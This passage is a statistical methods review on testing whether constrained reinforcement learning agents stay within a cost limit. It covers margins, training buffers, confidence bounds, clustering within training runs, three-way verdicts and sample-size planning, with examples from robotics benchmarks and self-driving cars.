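The table gives both terms for the study's two generators and two benchmarks. The last column shows the comparator's effect recalculated relative to the original model, before any of this training.

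| Generator and benchmark | Half the effect, as used | Twice the standard error | Half the effect, from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-RAE, GenEval | 5.55 | 2.70 | 3.25 |
| Scale-RAE, DPG-Bench | 2.25 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Show-o2, GenEval | 3.70 | 2.30 | 1.90 |
| Show-o2, DPG-Bench | 1.90 | 0.96 | 0.45 |

The noise term, set at two standard errors, did not determine any of the four margins. Chen and Pan calculate that it would have needed to be at least 3.22 standard errors to determine one. This is partly because they measured the comparator's effect from a model that training had damaged. On Scale-RAE, self-judged training lowered the GenEval score from 49.5 to 44.9, so the comparator's score of 56.0 counted as a gain of 11.1 points instead of 6.5. Measured from the original model, the effects would be small enough for the noise term to determine three of the four margins.

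The baseline leads to lenient thresholds, though it is defensible for measuring how much external judging contributes. To pass on DPG-Bench, a method needed a lower confidence bound above 76.75 on Scale-RAE and above 84.0 on Show-o2, after allowing for uncertainty in the comparator. The original models scored 76.9 and 85.0, so a method could pass this half of the test while leaving a generator slightly worse than before training. It also had to pass on GenEval, where the thresholds were just above the original scores.

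With one picture in 16 sent to the outside judge, the method scored higher than the comparator on both benchmarks and both generators. All four lower bounds on the difference were above zero, so the study's main result would have passed even with a margin of zero. The margin does matter for the claim about one picture in 64, because the lower bound for Scale-RAE on GenEval was −4.30, which is within the margin of 5.55 but outside the recalculated margin of 3.25.

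Chen and Pan include the noise term to avoid an implausibly tight margin when the comparator has little effect. The FDA instead ruled out aspirin as a comparator when its effect proved too uncertain. If a comparator barely works, a margin based on noise allows a study that can't show much. A safety test would have the same problem if δ were the larger of a justified tolerance and some multiple of the standard error. Researchers can avoid this by using the tolerance alone as δ and reporting the result as unresolved if the data are too noisy.

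### Training to a lower target

The main objection to any positive margin is that it allows agents that break the limit to pass. If 25 is the largest cost allowed, an agent with a true cost of 25.9 is unsafe, but a test with δ = 1 is designed to pass it given enough data. The excess affects the people or equipment that the limit protects in the same way whether or not the test tolerates it.

Designers can avoid this by keeping δ at zero and training the agent to stay below the limit by a buffer. With a limit of 25 and a buffer of 2, they give the training algorithm a target of 23 but still test the result against 25. For Lagrangian methods, this means changing one number in the rule that adjusts the penalty. Training then tends to settle near 23 for the same reason it would otherwise settle near 25. Allowing for uncertainty with a buffer reduces the reward to the agent's owner, whereas allowing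 for it with a margin above the limit leaves other people to bear the extra harm.

The CRAX runs in which PPOLag's cost followed limits of 15, 25 and 35 give some idea of how much a buffer reduces reward. Tomilin and colleagues found that tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward by substantially more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it. A buffer of 10 units therefore causes a large loss of reward.

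A small buffer should reduce reward much less. Suppose a designer has two policies, with expected costs of 25 and 15, and picks one at random before each episode, choosing the first 80% of the time. The expected cost is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 15 = 23, and the expected reward is lower than the first policy's by a fifth of the difference between the two. If a single policy can also act at random, the best one for a target of 23 does at least as well as the best such mixture. So a buffer of 2 need not reduce reward by more than a fifth of what would be lost by lowering the target from 25 to 15, although training may not find the best policy.

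Comparing different methods is a poor way to estimate how much reward a buffer sacrifices, because other differences between the methods can easily affect reward more than the buffer does. On the easiest Point Goal task, PPOCost, which subtracts costs from reward, had a cost of 10.2 and a reward of 27.1, against 24.9 and 34.3 for PPOLag. If the methods were otherwise equal, each unit of cost would be worth about 0.5 units of reward, and a buffer of 2 would reduce PPOLag's reward by about 3%. But on Point Circle, PPOCost had less than half of PPOLag's cost (11.9 against 25.3) and still earned more reward (103.8 against 89.9).

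Ordinary tuning can also raise reward with little change in cost. On Point Push, Tomilin and colleagues reduced the setting that controls how far each PPO update can move the policy. PPOLag's reward rose from 25.3 to 81.2, while its cost hardly changed (24.6 and 24.9). A designer who has not yet tuned such settings may be able to recover the reward lost to a buffer without using any more of the limit.

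The buffer needed depends on the test's precision. With a standard deviation of 2, the measured mean must be below 23.8 to pass the strict test with ten runs, below 23.1 with five and below 21.6 with three. To pass reliably, an agent's true cost must be lower still, because an agent whose true cost is exactly 23.1 will measure above that value about half the time. More training runs therefore reduce both the buffer and the reward the designer gives up to get it.

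A buffer doesn't help if nobody can retrain the policy. The owner can then test it on more episodes, restrict its use to conditions in which its cost is lower, or accept that the claim remains unresolved. Current benchmarks also discourage buffers. Under the CRAX ranking, a method trained to a target cost of 23 will often rank below one trained to a target of 25 whose measured cost happened to be 24.9. Under the strict test, the second method would count as safe only with very precise data, and the first would gain a place in the ranking in return for the reward it gave up.

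## How should the uncertainty be calculated and reported?

The strict test in the last section depends on an upper confidence bound, which researchers can calculate in several ways. With the same data, an agent can pass the test under one common method and fail it under another.

Suppose a researcher trains the hazard-zone robot five times and tests each policy for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps. The policies have mean costs of 14, 17, 19, 21 and 29, which average 20, and the limit is 25. Within each policy, episode costs have a standard deviation of 20. These invented figures resemble Moghimi and Ávila Pires's results on CarGoal1, where most of the variation was also between episodes of the same policy.

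| Method | Sample | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| t interval | 5 run means | 25.4 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 5 run means | 24.0 |
| Bootstrap of runs, then episodes | 5 runs of 100 episodes | 24.2 |
| Hoeffding | 5 run means | 567 |
| Normal interval | 500 pooled episodes | 21.5 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 500 pooled episodes | 39.7 |
| Hoeffding | 500 pooled episodes | 74.7 |

### The t interval and the bootstrap

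The t interval uses the formula from the last section. The five run means have a standard deviation of 5.66, so the bound is 20 + 2.13 × 5.66/√5 = 25.4, and the method fails the strict test. The formula assumes that run means are roughly normal, but five runs are too few to check this. The formula is unreliable when disasters are rare, because if none occur during the study, the bound reflects only the good runs.

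The percentile bootstrap uses resampling instead of assuming normality. The researcher draws five run means at random from the observed five, allowing repeats, and averages them. The researcher repeats this 10,000 times and takes the 95th percentile of the averages as the upper bound. Patterson and colleagues recommend this method as the default for most comparisons of algorithms, and a t interval when the data look normal enough.

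The bootstrap is a poor default for a safety claim with few runs. In the example, it gives an upper bound of 24.0, so the method passes. Colas and colleagues note that the bootstrap assumes a sample large enough to represent the underlying distribution, and five runs are rarely enough. No resampled average can exceed 29, the value from the worst run observed, even if a sixth run would have been much worse. Unlike the t formula, the bootstrap also doesn't account for uncertainty in the standard deviation. Even with normally distributed run means, the true mean lies above the bootstrap bound in roughly 11% of studies with five runs, 8% with ten and 6% with 20, instead of the intended 5%.

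A two-stage bootstrap draws five runs and then 100 episodes from each. It raises the bound only slightly, to 24.2, because 100 episodes measure each policy's mean fairly well. The run means already include the noise from using a finite number of episodes, so the second stage counts that noise twice. The extra width partly offsets the bootstrap's usual shortfall, but only by accident. Resampling whole runs is the stage that matters. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does the equivalent by resampling whole groups of related answers instead of single answers.

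### Bounds that need only a maximum cost

Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It needs independent observations and a largest possible cost b, here 1,000 because the robot can incur at most one unit per step. With costs between 0 and b, the 95% upper bound is

U = x̄ + b · √(ln 20 / (2n)).

With five run means, this is 20 + 547. The guarantee is valid but useless, because five runs can't rule out that the method occasionally produces a policy that gets stuck in a hazard zone for entire episodes.

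Empirical Bernstein bounds also use the observed standard deviation s, and reward data with little spread. A common form is

U = x̄ + s · √(2 ln 40 / n) + 7b · ln 40 / (3(n − 1)).

The last term shrinks quickly as n grows, so with 500 episodes this bound is 39.7, far below Hoeffding's 74.7. With five run means, it exceeds 1,000, the largest possible cost.

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) propose a test for buyers who receive a trained policy from a supplier and can't inspect how it works. For each task, they trained one policy with each of four algorithms and ran each policy for 10,000 episodes in each test condition. On a car navigation task, a policy trained with TRPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 28.88, and Hoeffding's inequality gave an upper bound of 43.88. The bound is 15 units above the mean, even after 10,000 episodes, because a single episode could have a cost of up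 to 1,000 and the calculation allows for nine test conditions. With one condition and 95% confidence, reducing the gap to 1 unit would take about 1.5 million episodes.

A smaller range of possible episode costs reduces the allowance. If the simulator ended each episode once its cost reached 100, the allowance would fall by a factor of ten. But this would change the estimand, because episodes that would have exceeded 100 would be cut short.

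### Exact bounds for violation rates

A violation rate needs no assumption about shape, because each episode either exceeds the limit or doesn't. If k of n independent episodes exceed it, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the rate p at which k or fewer violations would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i episodes out of n. The bound covers the true rate in at least 95% of studies at every sample size. The ordinary normal approximation lacks this guarantee, and it is least reliable when violations are rare, which is the case that matters most for safety claims. For example, after 50 episodes without a violation, it gives an interval of zero width.

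With no violations in n trials, the exact bound simplifies to 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems before deployment, reports that showing a failure rate is below 10% takes 29 trials without a failure, below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995.

The formula requires independent trials with the same chance of a violation. Fresh episodes of one policy meet that condition if the simulator resets fully between them. Pooling episodes from several policies violates it, since some policies exceed the limit more often than others. To describe a training method, researchers can instead treat each policy as one trial. In the invented study, one of the five policies has a mean cost above 25, and the exact upper bound on the share of such policies is 66%, if we ignore measurement error in the means.

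Larger studies can support stronger claims. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trains each variant of its method 50 times and estimates the probability that a new training run reaches a given stage of the task in most test episodes. Even if all 50 runs do, its 95% interval extends down to 92.9%.

### Why pooled episodes give intervals that are too narrow

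One calculation in the table treats all 500 episodes as one sample and gives an upper bound of 21.5, which the method passes easily. This bound is fair for the five policies taken together but not for the training method, because episodes from the same policy all depend on what that policy happened to learn in its training run.

Survey statisticians met the same problem when they interviewed several members of one household. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, cites their correction, the design effect:

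DEFF = 1 + ρ(m − 1).

Here m is the number of episodes per policy and ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between policies. In the invented study, ρ is only 0.065, but with 100 episodes per policy the design effect is 7.5, so the 500 episodes give about as much information as 67 independent ones. Running more episodes per policy barely helps, because there are still only five policies. Even with a million episodes per policy, the effective number would be below 77.

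Clustered standard errors apply this kind of correction automatically. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends them for language model tests that ask several questions about one passage. It describes a sliding scale from no change, when answers within a group are unrelated, to counting each group once, when they are identical. But the usual formulas need many groups. *GYROval* reports that the standard minimum is about 50 groups, and that with 11 to 20 groups the false positive rate is 8% to 12% instead of 5%. Five training runs, with each run as a group, are far too few. When every run has the same number of test episodes, a t interval over the run means is simpler and accounts for the small number of runs.

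Pooling episodes from separately trained policies can make a confidence interval much too narrow. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained PPO-Lagrangian ten times on a driving simulator's hardest setting and tested each policy for 50 episodes. Of the 500 episodes, 39.2% exceeded the limit of 25. Treating the episodes as independent gives a 95% interval of about 35% to 43%. But the rates for individual policies ranged from 16% to 72%, and a t interval computed from those ten rates runs from about 28% to 50%, two and a half times as wide.

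Tetteh and Fleming also trained a second method in two sets of runs. They meant to change a setting for the second set, but the change did not take effect, so both sets used the same configuration. In the first set, 19.4% of 500 episodes had a cost above 100, four times the limit. In the second, 27.6% of 250 did. A test that pools the episodes gives a p-value of about 0.01, a statistically significant difference even though the configuration was the same. When Tetteh and Fleming compared whole training runs instead, the p-value was 0.29. For this reason, they also resampled training runs, not episodes, to calculate intervals for the differences between methods.

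### How often bootstrap intervals miss

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of bootstrap intervals in reinforcement learning. *Position*, the paper reporting it, argues that reliable benchmarking requires more resources than most researchers have. They ran eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times each on 14 small tasks and treated the results as the true distributions. From these they drew 1,000 datasets at each of six sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm and task. For each dataset, they calculated bootstrap intervals for the algorithms' overall scores and checked whether the intervals contained the true scores. Their target was for all eight intervals to do so in 95% of datasets.

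With equal weight on every task, the confidence intervals missed the true value too often in small samples. Jordan and colleagues concluded that researchers shouldn't trust them with fewer than 100 runs per algorithm and task. That number is cautious for equal weights, because the caption to their plot gives a threshold of 50 runs for equal weights and 100 for a different weighting. An alternative weighting, which prevents any algorithm from ranking first just because the weights favour it, gave valid intervals from about ten runs, but they were too wide to separate the algorithms.

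Jordan and colleagues show the failure rates only as curves, but Jordan had earlier published numbers with other co-authors in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020). That study repeated an evaluation of four algorithms on nine simple tasks 1,000 times at each sample size.

| Runs per algorithm and task | Bootstrap intervals failed | Pairs of algorithms separated |
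|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.2% | 11% |
| 30 | 9.2% | 37% |
| 100 | 8.4% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 5.7% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 6.9% | 83% |

The intended failure rate was 5%. At most 83% of the pairs of algorithms were expected to be separated, because two of the algorithms performed almost equally. A method that makes no assumption about the distribution never failed, but it separated no algorithms until it had 10,000 runs. A version based on the t distribution failed in every repeat with ten runs, but never with 30 to 1,000 runs.

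Agarwal and colleagues had more encouraging results in 2021, finding that percentile bootstrap intervals were good with as few as ten runs on Atari 100k. The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Agarwal's team tested the median and the interquartile mean, which give little weight to extreme runs. Jordan and colleagues used the mean because they wanted a score that reflects bad runs, and they required several intervals to be right at once.

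Neither study tested costs. The figure of 100 runs is for ranking several algorithms by the mean reward of their final policies, rescaled and averaged over tasks. A safety claim about one method on one task involves a single interval, so fewer runs may be enough if the costs are close to normal. The claim also depends on the mean, so the reassuring result for trimmed scores doesn't apply to it. Even 100 runs are not always enough, because if one training run in 100 fails disastrously on average, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 runs will.

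### Three verdicts instead of two

Together with a lower bound L, calculated in the same way, the strict test has three possible verdicts:

- If U < d, the study has shown that the cost is within the limit.
- If L > d, the study has shown that the cost exceeds the limit.
- If the limit lies between L and U, the result is unresolved.

If a method's true cost is exactly at the limit, using two 95% bounds gives at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring it below the limit and at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring it above, provided the assumptions behind the bounds hold. The invented study is unresolved because the limit of 25 lies between its bounds of 14.6 and 25.4. For PPO-Lagrangian on the hardest driving setting, the ten run means give bounds of about 100 and 199, so it clearly exceeds the limit.

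On the easiest setting, Tetteh and Fleming trained the method only three times, and the resulting policies had mean costs of 126, 67 and 50, each at least twice the limit. The t bounds on the method's average cost are 13 and 149. The limit lies between them, so whether the method meets it on average is unresolved. That should not reassure a buyer, who should reject each of the three policies on the evidence of its own episodes.

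Other evaluators already use a third verdict. If an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 90 of 100 trials, *AgentAssay* (2026), a testing tool for AI agents, returns "inconclusive" because the confidence interval extends down to 82.6%. *R-BED* calls such claims unresolved and, if the possible consequences are serious, does not permit deployment until they are all resolved. Without such a rule, developers could treat "not shown to be unsafe" as permission to proceed.

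GS and colleagues use only "pass" and "fail", which hides results that are unresolved. They count an episode as a failure if the policy doesn't complete the task or has a cost above 100, and they allow a failure rate of at most 5%. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy on the car task failed in 4.60% of episodes, with an upper bound of 5.10%, and received a "fail". The matching lower bound is about 4.1%, so the result is unresolved. With small random errors added to its actions, the same policy failed in 4.44% of episodes, with an upper bound of 4.93%, and received a "pass". The rates suggest that the policy performed about equally well in both conditions and that 10,000 episodes were not quite enough to show whether its failure rate was above or below 5%, but a reader who saw only the verdicts might think the random errors made it safer.

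### What a results table should contain

Readers can't reach any of these verdicts themselves from a mean with an unexplained number after a ± sign. They could with the following entries, which use the invented study as an example, with invented violation rates.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Expected cost per episode of the final policy, averaged over training runs, with default simulator settings |
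| Limit and margin | d = 25, δ = 0 |
| Training runs | 5 started, 5 analysed |
| Test episodes | 100 per run, up to 1,000 steps each |
| Mean cost | 20.0 (95% bounds: 14.6 and 25.4) |
| Interval method | One-sided t bounds over run means |
| Violation rate | 24% of episodes, from 12% to 44% by run |
| Worst run | Mean cost of 29.0 |
| Exclusions | None |
| Verdict | Unresolved |

The violation rate and the worst run take up little space and give information that the mean leaves out. Here they show that one policy in five exceeded the limit on average and violated it in nearly half of its episodes. Printing every run's mean cost, as Tetteh and Fleming do, is better still because readers can then calculate any interval they prefer.

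The table should include episode length because cutting episodes short can hide bad behaviour. Patterson and colleagues tested one algorithm on a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, and stopped episodes after 200, 500 or 10,000 steps. The short cutoff made the algorithm look better and more consistent, because an agent that got stuck was soon moved back to the start. A short cutoff would also reduce a cost that accumulates step by step.

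Some papers come close to this standard. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ten training runs per method and 1,000 test episodes per run. It reports intervals over the ten runs, the share of episodes in which every state was safe, the largest violation in any episode and the lowest share of safe episodes in any run. The last two measures are important because the main tables summarise the runs by the interquartile mean, which can ignore the worst ones. The paper also reports using ten-episode tests to choose which saved version of each policy to evaluate, rather than always using the final one, and this selection step is part of the estimand.

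### The case against a line, and Bayesian reporting

Any cutoff between pass and fail is easy to misuse. Upper bounds of 24.9 and 25.1 represent almost the same evidence, but only the first gets the label that researchers want. In the invented study, a researcher could get that label by switching from the t interval to the bootstrap. Readers may also remember the label but forget the estimand, and take "safe in simulation, on average" to mean "safe". Adding a third verdict makes the cutoff less abrupt but creates a second cutoff.

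These are good reasons to print the bounds next to every verdict and to choose the interval method in advance, but someone must still decide whether to install the robot. *R-BED* records the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the decision to deploy separately, so that passing a test does not by itself authorise deployment.

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the expected cost is below the limit. It starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the analyst believes about the cost before the study, and updates it with the data. With normally distributed run means and a standard prior that carries very little information, the invented study gives a 94% probability that the method's expected cost is below 25, and a 99% probability that it is below 30. The same model gives only a 77% probability that the next training run would produce a policy with a measured mean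 below 25. An engineer who plans to train and install one robot needs this last figure, which the t bound doesn't provide.

Bayesian models can also directly represent how episodes are grouped within runs. *Position* (2025) warns against normal approximations in small tests of language models. It compares several kinds of interval on simulated groups of related questions and singles out a Bayesian method that models the groups explicitly.

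But a probability can be misused too. If a regulator demands 95%, there is again a pass/fail threshold, and with this prior the result is the same as the t test's. A stronger prior can change the answer a lot. Suppose we treat the standard error of 2.5 as exact. A sceptic might expect a cost near 25, because Lagrangian training aims for the limit, and choose a normal prior centred on 25 with a standard deviation of 2. The probability of a cost below 25 is then 89%. If the developer centres the same prior on 20, the probability is over 99.9%.

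The developer's prior therefore needs the same scrutiny as a margin. A prior based on published results for similar methods is easier to defend than one based on confidence in a new design. Reporting the result under a sceptical prior as well shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of prior. Unlike the posterior probability, the 95% bound limits how often unsafe methods pass regardless of the prior, if its assumptions hold. When other people have to rely on the claim, that is a good reason to base the verdict on the bound and report the probability beside it.

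## How many training runs and test episodes are needed?

The invented study of the hazard-zone robot was inconclusive because its upper bound on cost, 25.4, exceeded the limit of 25. Even if the method's true cost was the measured 20, it had only about an even chance of passing the strict test with five training runs. A researcher can calculate this before training anything, because the number of runs needed follows from the spread of the results and the distance between the true cost and the limit.

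### The sample-size formula

A run's measured mean cost varies for two reasons. Policies from different seeds have different expected costs, with a standard deviation of σ_b, and the episodes of one policy differ from each other, with a standard deviation of σ_w. Averaging m test episodes shrinks the second source of variation but not the first, so one run's measured mean has a variance of σ_b² + σ_w²/m. For the average of n runs, the standard error is

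SE = √((σ_b² + σ_w²/m) / n).

A method passes the strict test if its measured average is at least z_α standard errors below the limit d, where z_α is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. A method whose true cost μ is exactly that far below the limit passes only half the time. To pass 80% of the time, it needs another z_β = 0.842 standard errors of distance. The gap d − μ must therefore be at least (z_α + z_β) · SE, and solving for n gives

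n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² (σ_b² + σ_w²/m) / (d − μ)².

With these error rates, the first factor is 6.18. If σ_b = 4 and σ_w = 20, which are similar to the spreads inferred earlier for CarGoal1, and each run has 100 test episodes, the variance of a run's mean is 16 + 4 = 20. If the true cost is 23, the gap is 2 and n is 6.18 × 20/4, or about 31 runs.

| True expected cost | Runs needed, 100 episodes each | Runs needed, unlimited episodes |
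|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 4 |
| 22 | 14 | 11 |
| 23 | 31 | 25 |
| 24 | 124 | 99 |
| 24.5 | 495 | 396 |

The formula treats the spread as known. A t test estimates it from the same runs, so it needs one or two more runs than the table gives. This matters mainly in the first row.

Halving the gap between the true cost and the limit quadruples the number of runs needed. If the true cost is exactly 25, the formula has no solution, because the test is designed to pass such a method 5% of the time, however many runs are used. Lagrangian methods are usually in this situation unless their designers train them with a buffer.

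Current papers use far smaller samples than these. With the same spreads and a true cost of 23, a method has about a 21% chance of passing with five runs and 37% with ten. Some methods also vary more between runs. In Moghimi and Ávila Pires's results for Ant, the run averages had a standard deviation of about 10. If that method's true cost is 20.2, as measured, it would need about 27 runs for an 80% chance of showing that it stays within the limit, and they had five.

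### More runs or more episodes

Extra test episodes are tempting because they are usually much cheaper than extra training runs, but they soon stop helping. For a true cost of 23, the trade-off looks like this:

| Test episodes per run | Training runs needed | Test episodes in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 643 | 643 |
| 10 | 87 | 870 |
| 100 | 31 | 3,100 |
| 1,000 | 26 | 26,000 |
| Unlimited | 25 | – |

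The best choice depends on prices. If a training run costs T and a test episode costs e, the cheapest design uses

m = (σ_w/σ_b) · √(T/e)

episodes per run. A CRAX training run lasts 500 million steps, as much as 500,000 test episodes of 1,000 steps, so the formula recommends about 3,500 episodes per policy. They would add less than 1% to the computation. Researchers who test a simulated policy for only 20 episodes are therefore saving almost nothing.

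The advice changes if the policy learns in a fast simulator but is tested on a real machine. Suppose one training run uses as many resources as four real episodes. The design that uses the fewest resources is then to train 87 policies and test each for ten episodes, which is equivalent to 1,218 real episodes. Training 31 policies and testing each for 100 episodes would be equivalent to 3,224.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) trained two types of network to pick up a ball in a small grid world, with 30 seeds each, and tested every final policy several times on the same 64 maps. This design separates differences between seeds from differences between maps and from chance in individual episodes. About ten seeds per network type, used in pairs, were enough to detect a 10-point difference in final success rate. Detecting the same difference took about a hundred when each run was simply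 classified as having learned the task or not. Chance in the test episodes accounted for 76% of the variation in that classification.

Classifying a single run as safe or unsafe is also unreliable when the policy is tested on too few episodes. With 100 episodes and σ_w = 20, a policy's measured mean cost has a standard error of 2, so a policy with a true cost of 24 would appear to exceed the limit of 25 in 31% of tests. Counting the runs below the limit also discards most of the information in their mean costs. A researcher making a claim about the share of unsafe policies needs that count, and should test each policy on enough episodes to classify it reliably.

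When two agents play the same maps, a hard map raises both agents' costs, so its effect largely cancels out when they are compared with each other, but not when either is compared with a fixed limit. In Reveron-Fonseca's model, a claim about new maps therefore has an extra variance term, the variance between maps divided by the number of maps, which does not shrink as seeds are added. For the robot, suppose that layouts differ in difficulty with a standard deviation of 10 units and every policy is tested on the same 100 layouts. The layouts alone then contribute a standard error of 1 unit. With a gap of 2 units, an 80% chance of passing requires a total standard error of at most 0.8, so no number of training runs would be enough. Drawing new layouts for every policy solves the problem without adding training runs or test episodes.

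### Rare violations

The formula above is for averages. If the claim is that violations are rare, the number of violations matters more than the spread of costs, and the best possible result is none at all. Solving the exact bound for a clean record, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for n gives the number of clean episodes needed to exclude a violation rate of p:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

After n episodes without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. It gives 300 clean episodes for a rate of 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%, close to the exact figures of 299 and 2,995.

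The same calculation applies to training runs, with much less comfortable results. If none of the final policies in a study is unsafe, the share of unsafe policies that the method produces could still be as high as this:

| Training runs, none unsafe | 95% upper bound on the share of unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Three good seeds are therefore compatible with a method that fails more often than it succeeds.

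These numbers are minimums, and a policy that is only slightly better than required will rarely complete that many episodes without a violation. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.5%, half the 1% to be excluded, has a 22% chance of completing 299 episodes without one. To have an 80% chance, its true rate must be below about 0.075%. A larger test that tolerates some violations gives such a policy a better chance of passing. The upper bound is below 1% after 473 episodes with one violation, or after 628 with two. The test needs roughly 2,000 episodes to give a policy with a true rate of 0.5% an 80% chance of passing. Researchers have to fix the number of episodes in advance, since otherwise they could keep testing after each violation until the bound happened to fall below 1%.

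### Miles without a fatal crash

The best-known application of this arithmetic is to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate, to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

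Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015 without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate as high as about 200 times that of human drivers. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles for human drivers, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show an injury rate no higher than theirs.

A fleet that does have fatal crashes needs even more driving. If its death rate is similar to the human one, estimating that rate to within 20% takes 96 deaths, which Kalra and Paddock translate into 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. By the sample-size formula, a fleet whose true death rate is 20% below the human rate needs about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that its rate is lower at all.

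Those calculations use no information about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list by a co-author of a later paper on the problem, argues that this is unrealistic, because nobody puts a car on the road without extensive precautions. It is more useful to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence that engineers already had. Suppose they were 90% sure before the test that the car's death rate was below the human one, and that an exponential distribution describes their beliefs about that rate. They would then need about 64 million miles without a death to become 95% sure, instead of 275 million. The reduction comes entirely from the initial 90%, so that figure needs its own evidence.

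According to the post, calculations are still useful if they assume ideal conditions, in which the car and its surroundings never change and every mile counts as evidence. A claim that the evidence does not support even under these conditions is too optimistic. By this standard, developers in 2025 were still claiming high levels of safety from seriously inadequate evidence. Trained agents rarely meet the ideal conditions either, because retraining produces a new policy. Episodes without violations under the old policy support a claim about the new one only if there is reason to think the two behave alike.

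### Sample sizes in two studies from 2026

The same sample-size calculation applies to small improvements in language models trained by reinforcement learning. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured a standard deviation between seeds of about 5 percentage points. With that much variation, 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, a comparison of two configurations needs 16 seeds per configuration to detect a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. Many published gains are about 2 points and come from one to three seeds.

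A one-sided test against a fixed limit needs far fewer runs. At the same spread, detecting a gap of 2 points would take 39 runs in total instead of 198. Detecting gaps of 3 and 5 points would take 18 and 7 runs.

Verma warns against using the standard deviation between checkpoints of one run, or between the questions in one test, in such a calculation, because neither measures how much the result would change if the training were repeated. The standard deviation between training runs also differs a lot from task to task. For agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data, *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) found average variances between seeds of 0.0012 to 0.0056, depending on the method and task, and described them as small. These variances correspond to standard deviations of 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 2 percentage points would take about 47 seeds per method at the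 lower end and 220 at the upper end.

The second study had too few test tasks. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Stateful CARS*, tested a guard for language-model agents that handle customer requests. The guard remembers which calls to the company's software have failed and blocks the agent from repeating them. They wanted to show that the guard does not reduce the agent's success by more than a preset margin of 0.10, and ran six variants of the experiment on the same 15 tasks. Four of the six failed the non-inferiority test because their intervals were wider than the margin. In two variants of one configuration, success rose by 0.133 in one and fell by 0.133 in the other.

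The average difference across all six was zero, with an interval from −0.089 to +0.100. The lower end is just inside the margin, so the pooled result alone would have passed. Shihab and colleagues still call the question unresolved and estimate that resolving it would take 10 to 100 times as many tasks. They are right, because the average covers different models and gives little information about any one of them.

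Their estimate can be checked against the results for one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the guard added, it succeeded on three of the 15 tasks it had failed without the guard, and failed on two it had completed. If the outcome changes on a third of all tasks and the guard makes no difference on average, a one-sided 5% test needs about 200 tasks for 80% power. The collection from which they took the 15 contains only 115. This calculation is about task success, but a safety test with a margin of 0.10 on the violation rate would have the same problem.

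### Estimating the spread from a pilot

The formula requires σ_b and σ_w, which nobody knows before training. Researchers usually estimate them with a pilot study, for which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests about ten seeds. The guide takes the spread from the pilot, but the difference to be detected should be the smallest one that matters. For a safety test, this is the gap between the limit and the cost that the designers aim for. A pilot average of 21 is a poor basis for planning because it may be low by chance.

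Small pilot studies often underestimate how much results vary between runs. Colas and colleagues give an example in which five pilot runs produce a standard deviation 40% too low, an error that is large but not unusual. The researcher then plans seven runs per algorithm when 17 are needed. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more final runs than the sample-size formula gives.

The robot with a true cost of 23 needs 31 runs, but one pilot in ten would give an estimate of 8 or fewer with five seeds, 14 or fewer with ten, and 19 or fewer with 20. One remedy is to plan with a cautiously high value for the spread instead of the pilot's estimate. Multiplying the calculated number of runs by 2.4 after a pilot of five seeds, by 1.7 after ten, or by 1.4 after 20 gives 80% confidence that the sample is large enough.

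A 20-run pilot for a 31-run study is hard to justify if each run takes a lot of compute. Published results for similar methods could replace much of the pilot, which is another reason to report the mean cost of every run. However, a pilot of this size will often miss rare disasters, and the planned sample will then be far too small.

### Paired seeds and other ways to reduce the spread

Because n is proportional to the variance, halving the standard deviation cuts the number of runs needed by three quarters. Researchers comparing two agents can sometimes achieve this reduction by training both with the same seeds and analysing the differences. If the two agents' costs have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ across seeds, the variance of a difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), compared with 2σ² for unrelated runs.

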